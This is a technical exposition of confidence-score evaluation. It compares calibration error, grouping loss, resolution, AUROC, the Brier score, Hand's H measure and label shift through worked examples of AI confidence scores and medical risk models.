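$C$ is the success rate of all outputs with the same confidence. $Q$ is the chance that this output is correct, given everything available about it. Since $S$ depends only on $X$, $C$ is the average of $Q$ over the outputs that share a confidence value. The refinement loss in Murphy's two-part formula is the average of $C(1-C)$, and adding and subtracting the average of $Q^2$ splits it again:

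$$C(1-C) = E[Q \mid S] - E[Q \mid S]^2 = E[Q(1-Q) \mid S] + \operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S) .$$

The expected Brier score therefore has three parts:

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}} .$$

In *Calibrating sufficiently*, Tasche (2021) credits the name "grouping loss" to Meelis Kull and Peter Flach and suggests "information gap loss" as an alternative, which is perhaps clearer.

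Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate the formula with two kinds of case, equally common. The chance of success is 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, and the score is 0.5 for both. Half of all cases succeed, so the score is perfectly calibrated and miscalibration is 0. The grouping loss is

$$\tfrac12(0.5-0.9)^2 + \tfrac12(0.5-0.1)^2 = 0.16 .$$

Irreducible uncertainty is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the three parts add up to a Brier score of 0.25. Grouping loss makes up nearly two thirds of that score, but a reliability diagram would show a single point on the diagonal.

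In the running example, suppose that score B contains everything anyone could know about the outputs. Then $Q$ is 0.98 or 0.58, and score A has a grouping loss of 0.0256 and an irreducible uncertainty of 0.0644. The grouping loss equals B's resolution because A lacks exactly the information that B has. The remaining uncertainty is irreducible only given the information in $X$. With a richer $X$, B would have a grouping loss too. For example, if a careful reader could tell which of the 200 outputs with confidence 0.58 contain a mistake, $Q$ would be 0 or 1 for each of them, and B's grouping loss would be at least $0.2 \times 0.58 \times 0.42 = 0.049$.

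A score without grouping loss can also be useless for finding errors. The grouping loss is zero when $Q$ depends only on $S$, so that nothing else in $X$ would improve the prediction. If every output had the same 90% chance of being correct, given everything available, then score A would have no grouping loss and would be the best score possible, but nobody could find the errors with it or any other score. A calibration test can't distinguish this case from one where B was available and the system's designers failed to use it.

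### Estimates for neural networks

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes $Q$, only whether each output is correct. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a way to estimate a lower bound on it. In their example, a calibrated model assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Some of them could belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and the rest to one in which only 20% do. A researcher who has other information about these people can look for such subgroups.

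The method takes a bin of outputs with about the same confidence, divides them into regions by their other features, and compares the regions' success rates. For example, if outputs with confidence 0.7 fall into two equal regions with success rates of 60% and 80%, the variance between the regions, 0.01, is part of the grouping loss. The estimate is a lower bound because it misses differences within each region. To choose the regions, Perez-Lebel and colleagues fitted a decision tree to half of the data, using the activations in the network's next-to-last layer, and then measured success rates on the other half. They also subtracted the variance that arises by chance in small regions and the variance that arises because a bin covers a range of confidence values.

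They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On 30,000 pictures of things such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was calibrated overall but still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. After looking at the images, the researchers thought the regions partly reflected how realistic the pictures were. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they found little or no grouping loss. They found a similar pattern in BART, a language model they had trained to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. It had grouping loss on five topics that were absent from its training, but none that they could detect on the five it had trained on.

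A high estimate of this kind is more conclusive than a low one, because a low one may mean only that the tree missed the relevant difference. So the results for familiar data don't show that confidence there equalled the true chance of being correct.

*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the approach to language models that generate text. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) found that the same amount of grouping loss can make a user's decisions much worse or not affect them at all. It is most likely to make them worse when the recalibrated confidence is close to the user's threshold. In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, a user who wants to accept everything with at least a 50% chance should accept one kind and reject the other, but can't because both kinds have the same score. A user with a 5% threshold is unaffected, because they would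 accept both kinds even if the scores were different.

### Why recalibration can't recover the information

Two outputs with the same confidence before recalibration have the same confidence afterwards. Even ideal recalibration, which replaces $S$ with $C$, therefore does not change the grouping loss or the irreducible uncertainty. It turns score C into score B only because score C already gave the two groups different values. If a system gave every output a confidence of 0.999, recalibration would produce score A.

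Recalibration can lose information if it gives two different confidence values the same new value. A strictly increasing function avoids this and keeps the order of the outputs. Reducing the grouping loss requires a new score that uses more of $X$. The irreducible uncertainty remains unless the forecaster gets useful information that $X$ doesn't contain.

DeGroot and Fienberg gave an exact meaning to the idea that one score is more informative than another. Take two calibrated scores, and let $\nu_1(x)$ and $\nu_2(y)$ be the shares of outputs with each confidence value. The first score is *at least as refined* as the second if there is a rule $h(y \mid x)$, the probability of replacing the value $x$ by the value $y$, such that for every $y$

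$$\sum_x h(y \mid x)\,\nu_1(x) = \nu_2(y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_x h(y \mid x)\,x\,\nu_1(x) = y\,\nu_2(y) .$$

The rule turns the first score into an imitation of the second. The left-hand equation ensures that the imitation has each value as often as the original does, and the right-hand equation ensures that it is calibrated. Replacing both of B's values with 0.90 turns B into A, because $0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.58 = 0.90$. No rule can turn A into B. Someone who had only A could randomly assign 0.98 to 800 outputs and 0.58 to 200, but about 90% of the outputs in each group would be correct, so the right-hand equation would fail.

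For scores that may be miscalibrated, the corresponding relation is sufficiency, which Bröcker used to compare resolution. The imitation must then have the same distribution as the score it imitates among correct outputs and, separately, among wrong ones.

A constant score is the least refined of all calibrated scores, and one that is always 0 or 1 and always right is the most refined. Many pairs of scores in between cannot be ranked, because each score is more informative than the other for some purposes. For example, a calibrated score could give 50 of the wrong outputs a confidence of 0 and the other 950 outputs a confidence of about 0.947. A reviewer with time for 50 checks would find 50 errors with this score and about 21 with B. With time for 200 checks, the reviewer would find about 58 with this score and 84 with B.

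Weather forecasters and statisticians often combine the two requirements in the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*). That paper concerns forecasts of continuous quantities, but the principle also applies easily to yes-or-no outcomes. If a score is calibrated, each confidence value equals the success rate of its group. The variance of the confidence values, a natural measure of sharpness, therefore equals the resolution. This variance is 0 for A, 0.0256 for B and 0.09 for a perfect score.

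Taken literally, however, the principle would exclude score C and keep score A. Recalibrating first and then comparing sharpness makes more sense. Bröcker justifies this by showing that, of all the forecasts that can be derived from a given one, with or without added noise, the recalibrated version has the best expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule.

### Calibration without knowledge

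A designer who wants to use a constant score has to know the base rate, but in some settings a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who states a probability for each event in a sequence, such as rain on successive days, can bring those probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies without knowing what produces the sequence. The forecaster must be allowed to randomise, but the result holds for any sequence.

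Randomising is necessary because an opponent who could predict each forecast and control the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) sketch a proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature, in which the forecaster's loss is the calibration error. Suppose Nature has to announce its strategy, which may be random. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest of the values $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$, and end up nearly calibrated. This works against any strategy Nature could announce, so by the minimax theorem the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that does as well without any announcement.

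Calibration alone therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who knows no meteorology from one who knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra also report a more general theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster also has a strategy for nearly always passing it.

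These theorems require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. A system that gets no feedback on which of its outputs were wrong can't follow such a strategy. For AI confidence scores, the constant score is usually the more relevant example, since an earlier test can supply the base rate.

A forecaster who adopted the randomised strategy would become calibrated by ignoring everything they knew about the weather. Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise, which they identify with a low refinement loss. They call this *calibeating*. Calibeating a forecaster means getting a Brier score no higher than that forecaster's refinement loss, and so beating their score by at least the amount of their miscalibration.

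After the outcomes are known, this is recalibration. Foster and Hart showed that it can also be done while the forecasts are still coming in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. With score C, the method replaces a new output's confidence of 0.95 with the success rate so far among outputs with confidence 0.95. If the outputs kept coming in the same proportions, the replacements would approach 0.98 and 0.58, and the Brier score would approach B's 0.0644.

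Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, explain why this works so well. Each distinct forecast value is a separate, simple prediction problem: finding the best constant. Over $T$ forecasts with $m$ distinct values, the total excess loss under the Brier score grows in proportion to $m \log T$, so the average excess per forecast shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

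Calibeating preserves the information in the original forecasts but adds none. Applied to score A, it gives the overall success rate so far, with a Brier score near 0.09. The guarantee also depends on the scoring rule. In their 2026 paper, Foster and Hart show that a calibrated forecaster is calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, but that a forecaster who calibeats another under the Brier score may not do so under a different rule. This is because refinement losses under different rules can rank forecasters differently, as with the two scores above that have no ranking. The guarantee holds under all bounded rules if the new forecaster matches the refinement of both sets of forecasts taken together.

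### Is the constant score a straw man?

A calibrated score that never changes is enough to show that calibration doesn't imply discrimination, even though hardly anyone would deploy one. Ordinary methods can also produce constant scores. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes a decision tree with a single node, which gives every case the same probability. Its calibration loss is 0, its grouping loss is 0.15 and its total expected loss is 0.5. Another tree in the same example has a slightly lower grouping loss, 0.12, but a calibration loss of 0.29 and a total of 0.75, so someone choosing between the two by total loss would choose the constant one.

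Scores that vary only a little are nearly as unhelpful. Suppose 500 outputs have confidence 0.91, the other 500 have 0.89, and each value matches the fraction of correct outputs in its group. A reviewer who rechecked 200 outputs from the lower group would find 22 errors on average, compared with 20 in a sample of 200 chosen at random from all 1,000.

But the critic is right about calibrated scores that vary a lot. When a score is calibrated, its resolution equals the variance of its confidence values, so a score that varies a lot must separate correct outputs from wrong ones to some degree. Anyone who knows that a score is calibrated can use a histogram of its values to work out how well it discriminates. The constant score is a serious problem only when people report a calibration error without the histogram, because score A and a perfect score both have a calibration error of zero.

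### Calibration within subgroups

Another reply is that a stricter definition of calibration would exclude the constant score. Suppose that the 200 outputs with confidence 0.58 under score B are answers about law and the other 800 are answers about arithmetic. Score A is calibrated overall, but it gives the legal answers a confidence of 0.90 when only 58% of them are correct. If the designers required calibration within each subject, they would have to reject score A.

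Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this requirement *multicalibration* in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A multicalibrated score is approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. Multicalibration does produce discrimination if the groups have different success rates. Any score calibrated within each subject must average 0.58 on law and 0.98 on arithmetic, so it is at least as refined as B. Gopalan and Hu report more broadly that multicalibration over a rich collection of groups leads to low losses for many loss functions at once.

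The protection extends only to differences between the chosen groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions are calibrated within the group, but they don't distinguish the members who are likely to repay from the rest. Adding the creditworthy members as another group solves this if the lender can identify them from the available data. Calibration on every possible group would amount to perfect prediction, which nobody can learn from a small sample, so the researchers restrict the collection to reasonably large groups that a specified kind of computation can pick out from the data.

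To find errors, we would ideally want a score calibrated within the group of wrong outputs, since it would be 0 for every one of them. But nobody can identify that group beforehand, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on such groups. In their example, a forecaster predicts rain a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities, giving an 80% chance each day in the first city and 20% in the second. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the second city's sunny days. But nothing known in advance distinguished the sunny days from the rainy ones, so the forecasts were as good as they could be.

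The strictest requirement, which Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration, is that confidence must equal $Q$. It eliminates grouping loss and rules out a constant score unless every output has the same chance of being correct. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guaranteeing strong calibration for individual cases is impossible in general, and they collected passages from well-regarded books and papers that blur the difference between it and ordinary calibration. The objection therefore holds for calibration within well-chosen groups, which can help find errors. But it doesn't support a safety argument that relies on a low overall calibration error, because score A has a calibration error of zero and still fails the stricter tests.

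## How AUROC relates to calibration error

The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, while the expected calibration error depends on the values themselves. In general, neither determines the other, but if a score is calibrated, the distribution of its values determines its AUROC.

Scores B and C have the same AUROC and different calibration errors. In both, 784 of the 900 correct outputs and 16 of the 100 wrong ones have the higher of the two values. There are 90,000 ways to pair a correct output with a wrong one. The correct output has higher confidence in $784 \times 84 = 65{,}856$ pairs, the two tie in $784 \times 16 + 116 \times 84 = 22{,}288$, and the wrong output has higher confidence in the other 1,856. With ties counting one half,

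$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{65{,}856 + \tfrac12 \times 22{,}288}{90{,}000} = 0.856 .$$

B's calibration error is 0, and C's is $0.8 \times 0.019 + 0.2 \times 0.37 = 0.089$. Score A also has a calibration error of 0, but all its pairs tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Any strictly increasing change to the confidence values leaves the AUROC unchanged, however much it worsens calibration. Replacing B's 0.98 and 0.58 with 0.002 and 0.001, for example, raises the calibration error to 0.898. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) gives a medical example in which a model assigns 0.52 to everyone with the disease and 0.51 to everyone else. The model discriminates perfectly, but its probabilities may not help anyone. A confidence score that assigned 0.52 to the correct outputs among the 1,000 and 0.51 to the incorrect ones would have an AUROC of 1 and a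 calibration error of 0.483.

### The AUROC of a calibrated score

If a score is calibrated, the histogram of its values is enough to calculate both its resolution and its AUROC, even if nobody knows which outputs are correct. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) calculates AUROC this way for models that predict patients' risk of disease.

Let $w(s)$ be the share of all outputs with confidence $s$. Among the correct outputs, the share with confidence $s$ is $s\,w(s)/\bar y$, and among the wrong ones it is $(1-s)\,w(s)/(1-\bar y)$. Now draw two outputs independently from the whole set and call their confidences $S$ and $T$. Write $\operatorname{sgn}(S-T)$ for 1 if $S$ is larger, −1 if $T$ is larger, and 0 if they tie. From the definition of the AUROC,

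$$2\,\text{AUROC} - 1 = P(S^{+} > S^{-}) - P(S^{+} < S^{-}) = \frac{E\left[S(1-T)\operatorname{sgn}(S-T)\right]}{\bar y(1-\bar y)} .$$

$S$ and $T$ have the same distribution, so exchanging them does not change this average. It replaces $S(1-T)$ with $T(1-S)$ and reverses the sign. Taking the mean of the two versions leaves half of

$$S(1-T) - T(1-S) = S - T ,$$

and $(S-T)\operatorname{sgn}(S-T)$ is the absolute difference $\lvert S-T\rvert$. Therefore

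$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{E\,\lvert S-T\rvert}{4\,\bar y(1-\bar y)} .$$

For score B, two random outputs have different confidence values with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, and those values are 0.4 apart. The average difference is therefore $0.32 \times 0.4 = 0.128$, and the AUROC is $0.5 + 0.128/0.36 = 0.856$, which matches the result from counting pairs.

The formula implies that a calibrated score can't have an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 only if the score is constant, and 1 only if every confidence value is 0 or 1.

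Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls an AUROC calculated this way the "implied AUC". He works on credit risk, where a lender has a default probability for each current borrower but doesn't yet know who will default. The calculation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so the implied AUC can be wrong if they aren't. For Cook's score of 0.52 and 0.51, it is 0.502, although the actual AUROC is 1. For score C, it is 0.867, which is close to the actual 0.856 only by coincidence. So a large difference between the implied and actual AUROC reveals miscalibration, but close agreement doesn't rule it out.

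### A bound on resolution

Resolution has a similar formula. For a calibrated score it equals the variance of the confidence values, and the variance of any quantity is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws:

$$\text{resolution} = \tfrac12\,E\,(S-T)^2 .$$

Two confidence values are never more than 1 apart, so the squared difference is never larger than the absolute difference. It follows that

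$$\text{resolution} \le \tfrac12\,E\,\lvert S-T\rvert = \bar y(1-\bar y)\,(2\,\text{AUROC}-1) ,$$

and dividing by the uncertainty term gives

$$\frac{\text{resolution}}{\text{uncertainty}} \le 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1 .$$

The left side is the share of the constant forecast's Brier score that a calibrated score removes. For B it is $0.0256/0.09 = 0.284$, and the right side is 0.711. For a calibrated score with only two values, the left side equals the right side times the gap between the values, which for B is $0.711 \times 0.4 = 0.284$. The bound also holds for score C, because recalibration would turn C into B without changing its resolution or its AUROC.

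This matters for systems that are nearly always right, because their confidence values can be close together and still rank outputs well. Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs a confidence of 0.999 and another 100 a confidence of 0.9. If these values are calibrated, 1 of the 1,000 and 10 of the 100 are wrong. The system's AUROC is 0.913, higher than B's, but its Brier score is only 8% lower than the constant forecast's.

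### Why calibrated risk models often fall well short of 1

Suppose that calibrated confidence values are spread evenly between two limits $a$ and $b$. Two random points on an interval are on average a third of its length apart, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{b-a}{12\,\bar y(1-\bar y)} .$$

If the values run from 0 (certain error) to 1 (certain success), the base rate is one half and the AUROC is $\frac12 + \frac13 = \frac56$, or about 0.83. This score is calibrated and covers the whole range, but it still misranks one in six pairs of a success and an error.

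The formula also explains why the same spread of risks can produce very different AUROCs. In Stern's example, the AUROC is 0.668 for a population with risks spread evenly from 0 to 2%, but 0.507 for one with risks spread evenly from 49% to 51%. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a system that is right 99% of the time, with calibrated confidence spread evenly between 0.98 and 1, also has an AUROC of 0.668. When two systems have very different error rates, the difference in their AUROCs can therefore reflect those error rates more than the quality of the confidence scores.

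In terms of the standard deviation of the values, the formula for an even spread becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + 0.289\,\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)} .$$

*Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) reports nearly the same coefficient for beta distributions, a more realistic family of curves. It ranges from 0.271 for a mean risk of 1% to 0.289 for a mean risk of 50%. Stern concludes that the AUROC of a risk model is best understood as a measure of how widely the predicted risks vary. This interpretation works for smooth distributions, but less well for scores with a few distinct values. For example, B's coefficient is only 0.2.

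Doctors usually judge models of heart disease by their AUROC, and Cook argues that they expect too much of it. She credits George Diamond with showing in 1992 that a perfectly calibrated model can't reach an AUROC of 1 in usual settings, and that the maximum is 0.83 if risk is spread evenly. The maximum depends on the population. It is only 0.63 if the average ten-year risk is 10% and most people are close to that average, but 0.89 if the average is 2.5% and one person in a hundred has a risk above 23%. For ten-year cardiovascular risk in the general population, Cook estimates that the maximum is between about 0.75 and 0.90.

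Irreducible uncertainty about who will become ill lowers the maximum AUROC, for miscalibrated models as well as calibrated ones. No score can rank people better than their true risks do, given the available information. Those true risks are calibrated, so calibration doesn't cause the lower maximum, although Cook describes it as a trade-off between discrimination and calibration. Cook contrasts predicting illness with diagnosing it, where the patient already has the disease or doesn't. An AI system's answer to a mathematics problem is more like a diagnosis, since it is already right or wrong when the system assigns its confidence. A low AUROC for such answers may mean only that the score leaves out information that someone could obtain.

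She also argues that the AUROC is insensitive to improvements that matter to patients. In data on 26,901 women from the Women's Health Study, adding HDL cholesterol to a model that already included age, blood pressure, smoking and total cholesterol raised the AUROC only from 0.77 to 0.78. But about 34% of the women whose estimated ten-year risk had been between 5% and 20% moved to a different risk category. The new category was more accurate for all but 6 of the 1,920 women who changed category. Treatment guidelines depend on these categories, so a doctor who looked only at the AUROC would have missed a useful change.

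Her explanation is that the AUROC uses only ranks, so telling a risk of 1.0% from one of 1.1% can count as much as telling 5% from 20%. If the model is calibrated, however, each pair of people contributes the difference between their risks to the formula above. That difference is 0.001 for the first pair and 0.15 for the second, so reversing the order of the second pair would lower the AUROC 150 times as much on average. Changing the risks without changing their order, such as by doubling every risk, doesn't affect the AUROC.

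### More resolution and a lower AUROC

Resolution and the AUROC can disagree about which of two calibrated scores is better. Score D gives a confidence of 0.02 to 50 outputs, of which 1 is correct, and 0.946 to the other 950, of which 899 are correct. It is calibrated (0.946 is 899/950, rounded) and singles out a small group of outputs that are almost certainly wrong. Its resolution is

$$0.05 \times 0.95 \times (0.946 - 0.02)^2 = 0.0408 ,$$

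well above B's 0.0256. But the average difference between two of its values is $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.926 = 0.088$, so its AUROC is $0.5 + 0.088/0.36 = 0.744$, well below B's 0.856.

The reason is that resolution squares the differences and the AUROC does not. D has a few very large differences, while B has many moderate ones. When a correct output is paired with a wrong one, D gives both the same confidence in 51% of pairs, compared with 25% for B, because 51 of the 100 errors are in D's large group.

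Score E swaps B's two values, giving 0.58 to the 800 outputs that are mostly correct and 0.98 to the other 200. The groups are the same, so E's resolution is still 0.0256. But E reverses B's ranking, so the AUROC falls to $1 - 0.856 = 0.144$.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| B | 0 | 0.856 | 0.0256 | 0.0644 |
| C | 0.089 | 0.856 | 0.0256 | 0.0921 |
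| D | 0 | 0.744 | 0.0408 | 0.0492 |
| E | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.0256 | 0.2244 |

Like Yates's Analyst B, score E is informative, but its higher value goes with the lower event rate. Resolution measures how informative a score is regardless of this direction, while the AUROC depends on both. A calibrated score can't have an AUROC below 0.5, so E's AUROC of 0.144 is enough to show that it is miscalibrated. Any strictly increasing transformation keeps the two values distinct and in the same order, which leaves the calibration error above 0.08.

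Economists know the average difference between two random draws from their work on inequality. Dividing it by twice the mean gives the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. For a calibrated score, with confidence in place of income,

$$2\,\text{AUROC} - 1 = \frac{\text{Gini index}}{1-\bar y} .$$

B's Gini index is 0.071, and $0.071/0.10 = 0.71$. Many papers on classifiers instead use "Gini coefficient" to mean $2\,\text{AUROC}-1$. *On the definition of a concentration function relevant to the ROC curve* (Gasparini and Sacchetto, 2020) gives a more general version that doesn't require calibration. It applies only if a score ranks cases by their likelihood ratio, which here is the frequency of a confidence value among correct outputs divided by its frequency among wrong ones. Every calibrated score meets this condition, and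 so does C, but E does not.

The Lorenz curve, from which the Gini index is calculated, shows when resolution and the AUROC must agree. For incomes, it gives the share of total income that goes to the poorest 5%, 20% or any other fraction of the population. For a calibrated score, it gives the share of correct outputs that fall in the lowest-ranked 5%, 20% or any other fraction of outputs. A lower curve is better because fewer correct outputs are ranked as suspicious. The lowest 5% of outputs contain 0.1% of the correct ones under D and 3.2% under B. The lowest 20% contain 15.9% under D and 12.9% under B. The curves cross, so D is better for a reviewer with time for 50 checks and B is better for one with time for 200.

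Delong and Wüthrich (2026) explain in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* that if the Lorenz curves of two calibrated predictors don't cross, the predictor with the lower curve has at least as much resolution under every scoring rule that rewards stating the true mean. The Gini index then gives the same ranking. If the curves cross, the rankings can differ, and Delong and Wüthrich expect crossings in most practical comparisons. In their example, which uses predicted amounts, such as insurance claims, instead of probabilities, two calibrated predictors both average 10. One has a variance of 335 and a Gini index of 0.21, and the other has a variance of 43 and a Gini index of 0.26.

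### Hand's objection to the AUROC

In *Measuring classifier performance*, the statistician David Hand (2009) argues that the AUROC evaluates each classifier by a different standard. He considers this a more basic fault than giving different results from other measures.

Suppose that accepting a wrong output costs $c$ and rejecting a correct one costs $1-c$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. With a calibrated score, the best policy is to accept an output if its confidence is above $c$, so each value of $c$ has its own best threshold. A researcher who doesn't know what the costs will be can calculate the smallest possible loss for many values of $c$ and average the results. The average depends on how much weight each value of $c$ gets. Hand shows that if the weights follow the distribution of the score's own values, then

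$$\text{average loss} = 2\,\bar y(1-\bar y)\,(1-\text{AUROC}) .$$

For B, 80% of the weight is on $c = 0.98$ and 20% is on $c = 0.58$. The smallest possible losses at these values are 0.018 and 0.058, and their weighted average is $0.8 \times 0.018 + 0.2 \times 0.058 = 0.026$, which equals $0.18 \times (1-0.856)$. For D, 95% of the weight is on $c = 0.946$ and 5% is on $c = 0.02$, and the weighted average loss is 0.046.

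So comparing B and D by AUROC means judging B mostly as if a wrong acceptance were 49 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and D mostly as if it were about 18 times as bad. But how much worse one error is than the other depends on what people use the outputs for, not on which confidence score they use. Hand likens such a comparison to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then saying the person with the larger number is taller.

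The comparison is clearer when both scores use the same costs. D has the lower loss if $c$ is between 0.02 and 0.767, and B does if $c$ is between 0.767 and 0.98. Their losses are equal if $c$ is below 0.02 or above 0.98. D is therefore the better choice for a user who considers accepting a wrong output as bad as rejecting a correct one, with a loss of 0.026 against 0.050 for B. If accepting a wrong output is nine times as bad, B is better, with a loss of 0.026 against 0.046 for D. The better choice changes from D to B at a ratio of about 3.3 to 1.

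The Brier score avoids Hand's objection because it uses the same weights for every score. It is exactly twice the average loss when the user accepts outputs with confidence above $c$ and all values of $c$ between 0 and 1 count equally. The average loss is 0.0322 for B and 0.0246 for D, half their Brier scores. On this interpretation, the AUROC and the Brier score rank B and D in opposite orders because they weight the values of $c$ differently.

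Hand's alternative is the *H measure*. It also uses fixed weights, but by default it gives more weight to moderate values of $c$ than to extreme ones, and it rescales the result so that 0 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. B scores 0.22 and D scores 0.47. Hand recommends that researchers who know something about the actual costs choose weights that reflect that knowledge, and also report the default version.

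He also points out that the AUROC can mislead when two ROC curves cross, a weakness that was already well known. He cites Provost and colleagues, who compared several classifiers on ten datasets and found that only one dataset had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

Delong and Wüthrich extend the objection from yes-or-no outcomes to predictions of any non-negative quantity. They prove that the Gini index of a calibrated predictor has two parts. One is a resolution term, but its loss function depends on the predictor's own distribution. The other is proportional to the predictor's average absolute distance from the mean, which isn't a resolution term under any of the scoring rules they consider suitable. They therefore prefer to choose one scoring rule beforehand and use the resolution term from its Murphy decomposition for all predictors.

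### The case for keeping the AUROC

Hand's objection applies to the AUROC when it is interpreted as an average of losses. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) points out that the objection doesn't affect the AUROC's ordinary meaning, which is the probability that a random correct output ranks above a random wrong one. That probability is defined the same way for every score.

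The objection also assumes, as *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) states, that the user decides each case using only its own score and a threshold, regardless of how other cases score. A reviewer who rechecks the 200 least confident outputs doesn't meet this condition, because whether an output is among those 200 depends on the other outputs' scores.

For this reviewer, the AUROC has a practical meaning that Hand himself describes. Suppose that the share of outputs to be rechecked could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every share equally likely. Then the average share of the errors that the reviewer finds is

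$$\frac{1-\bar y}{2} + \bar y \times \text{AUROC} .$$

It is 50% for A, 82% for B and 72% for D. How bad the errors are doesn't affect the figure, because the budget determines how many outputs the reviewer examines. But few reviewers are equally likely to have time for 5% and 95% of the outputs. If the budget will certainly be small, D is better despite its lower AUROC. Measures of errors for a given share of accepted outputs address this more directly.

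Flach and colleagues also defend the AUROC as an average loss. They argue that Hand's calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that users always choose the best threshold. Many users don't know which threshold is best, and the best one on test data may not be the best later. Flach and colleagues instead suppose that the cost $c$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that the threshold is the confidence of a randomly chosen output, whatever the cost. The expected loss then falls in a straight line as the AUROC rises, and the method of weighting is the same for every classifier. On their scale, which doubles the losses above, it is

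$$2\,\bar y(1-\bar y)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac12\left(\bar y^2 + (1-\bar y)^2\right) .$$

This gives 0.500 for A, 0.456 for D, 0.436 for B and 0.410 for a perfect score. The result is consistent, but it describes a user who chooses thresholds without considering how bad each kind of error is. Even with a perfect score, this user's loss is more than four fifths of what it would be with A. People who set acceptance thresholds for safety usually have some idea of how bad each kind of error is, so Hand's version describes them better.

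Flach and colleagues make a stronger case against the H measure. They show it is closely related to an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and consider its default weights no less arbitrary than equal ones. Hand had admitted that the default was partly arbitrary, but his main argument requires only that the weights be fixed.

### When the error rate changes

The AUROC and calibration also respond differently when a system starts making more mistakes. Suppose that the share of wrong outputs rises from 10% to 30%, but the correct outputs have the same distribution of confidence as before, and so do the wrong ones. Statisticians call this *label shift*. Of 1,000 new outputs, 700 are correct and 300 are wrong. With score B, 87.1% of the correct outputs and 16% of the wrong ones still have a confidence of 0.98:

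| Confidence | Correct before | Wrong before | Correct after | Wrong after | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 784 | 16 | 610 | 48 | 92.7% |
| 0.58 | 116 | 84 | 90 | 252 | 26.4% |

The AUROC compares the confidence of random correct outputs with that of random wrong ones. The distribution of confidence within each group has not changed, so the AUROC remains 0.856. But the error rate among outputs with confidence 0.98 rises from 2% to 7.3%, and the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.143. Someone who monitored only the AUROC would not notice that a program accepting outputs at 0.98 was letting through more than three times as many errors per accepted output.

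If the new base rate is known, the repair is simple. Tasche gives the standard formula, which replaces a confidence $p$ by

$$p' = \frac{\dfrac{\bar y'}{\bar y}\,p}{\dfrac{\bar y'}{\bar y}\,p + \dfrac{1-\bar y'}{1-\bar y}\,(1-p)} ,$$

where $\bar y'$ is the new base rate. With $\bar y = 0.9$ and $\bar y' = 0.7$, it turns 0.98 into 0.927 and 0.58 into 0.264, matching the table. The formula is strictly increasing, so the AUROC stays the same after the repair too.

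Label shift changes the proportions of patients and healthy people but leaves each group as it was, so AUROC stays the same. This is consistent with Stern's finding that the AUROC of a risk model depends heavily on the average risk, because Stern changes the average of a risk distribution while keeping its width constant, which changes how patients and healthy people differ. The repaired version of B has the same AUROC as before, but its resolution is 0.099, nearly four times as high.

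In practice, a change in the error rate may not be a label shift. Cook notes that studies have shown that a test's error rates among the sick and among the healthy can depend on how common the disease is, contrary to what doctors commonly believe. For example, a test may detect severe cases more easily than mild ones, so its performance depends on the mix of cases. Similarly, a system that makes more mistakes because it faces a new kind of question may also make them with more confidence.

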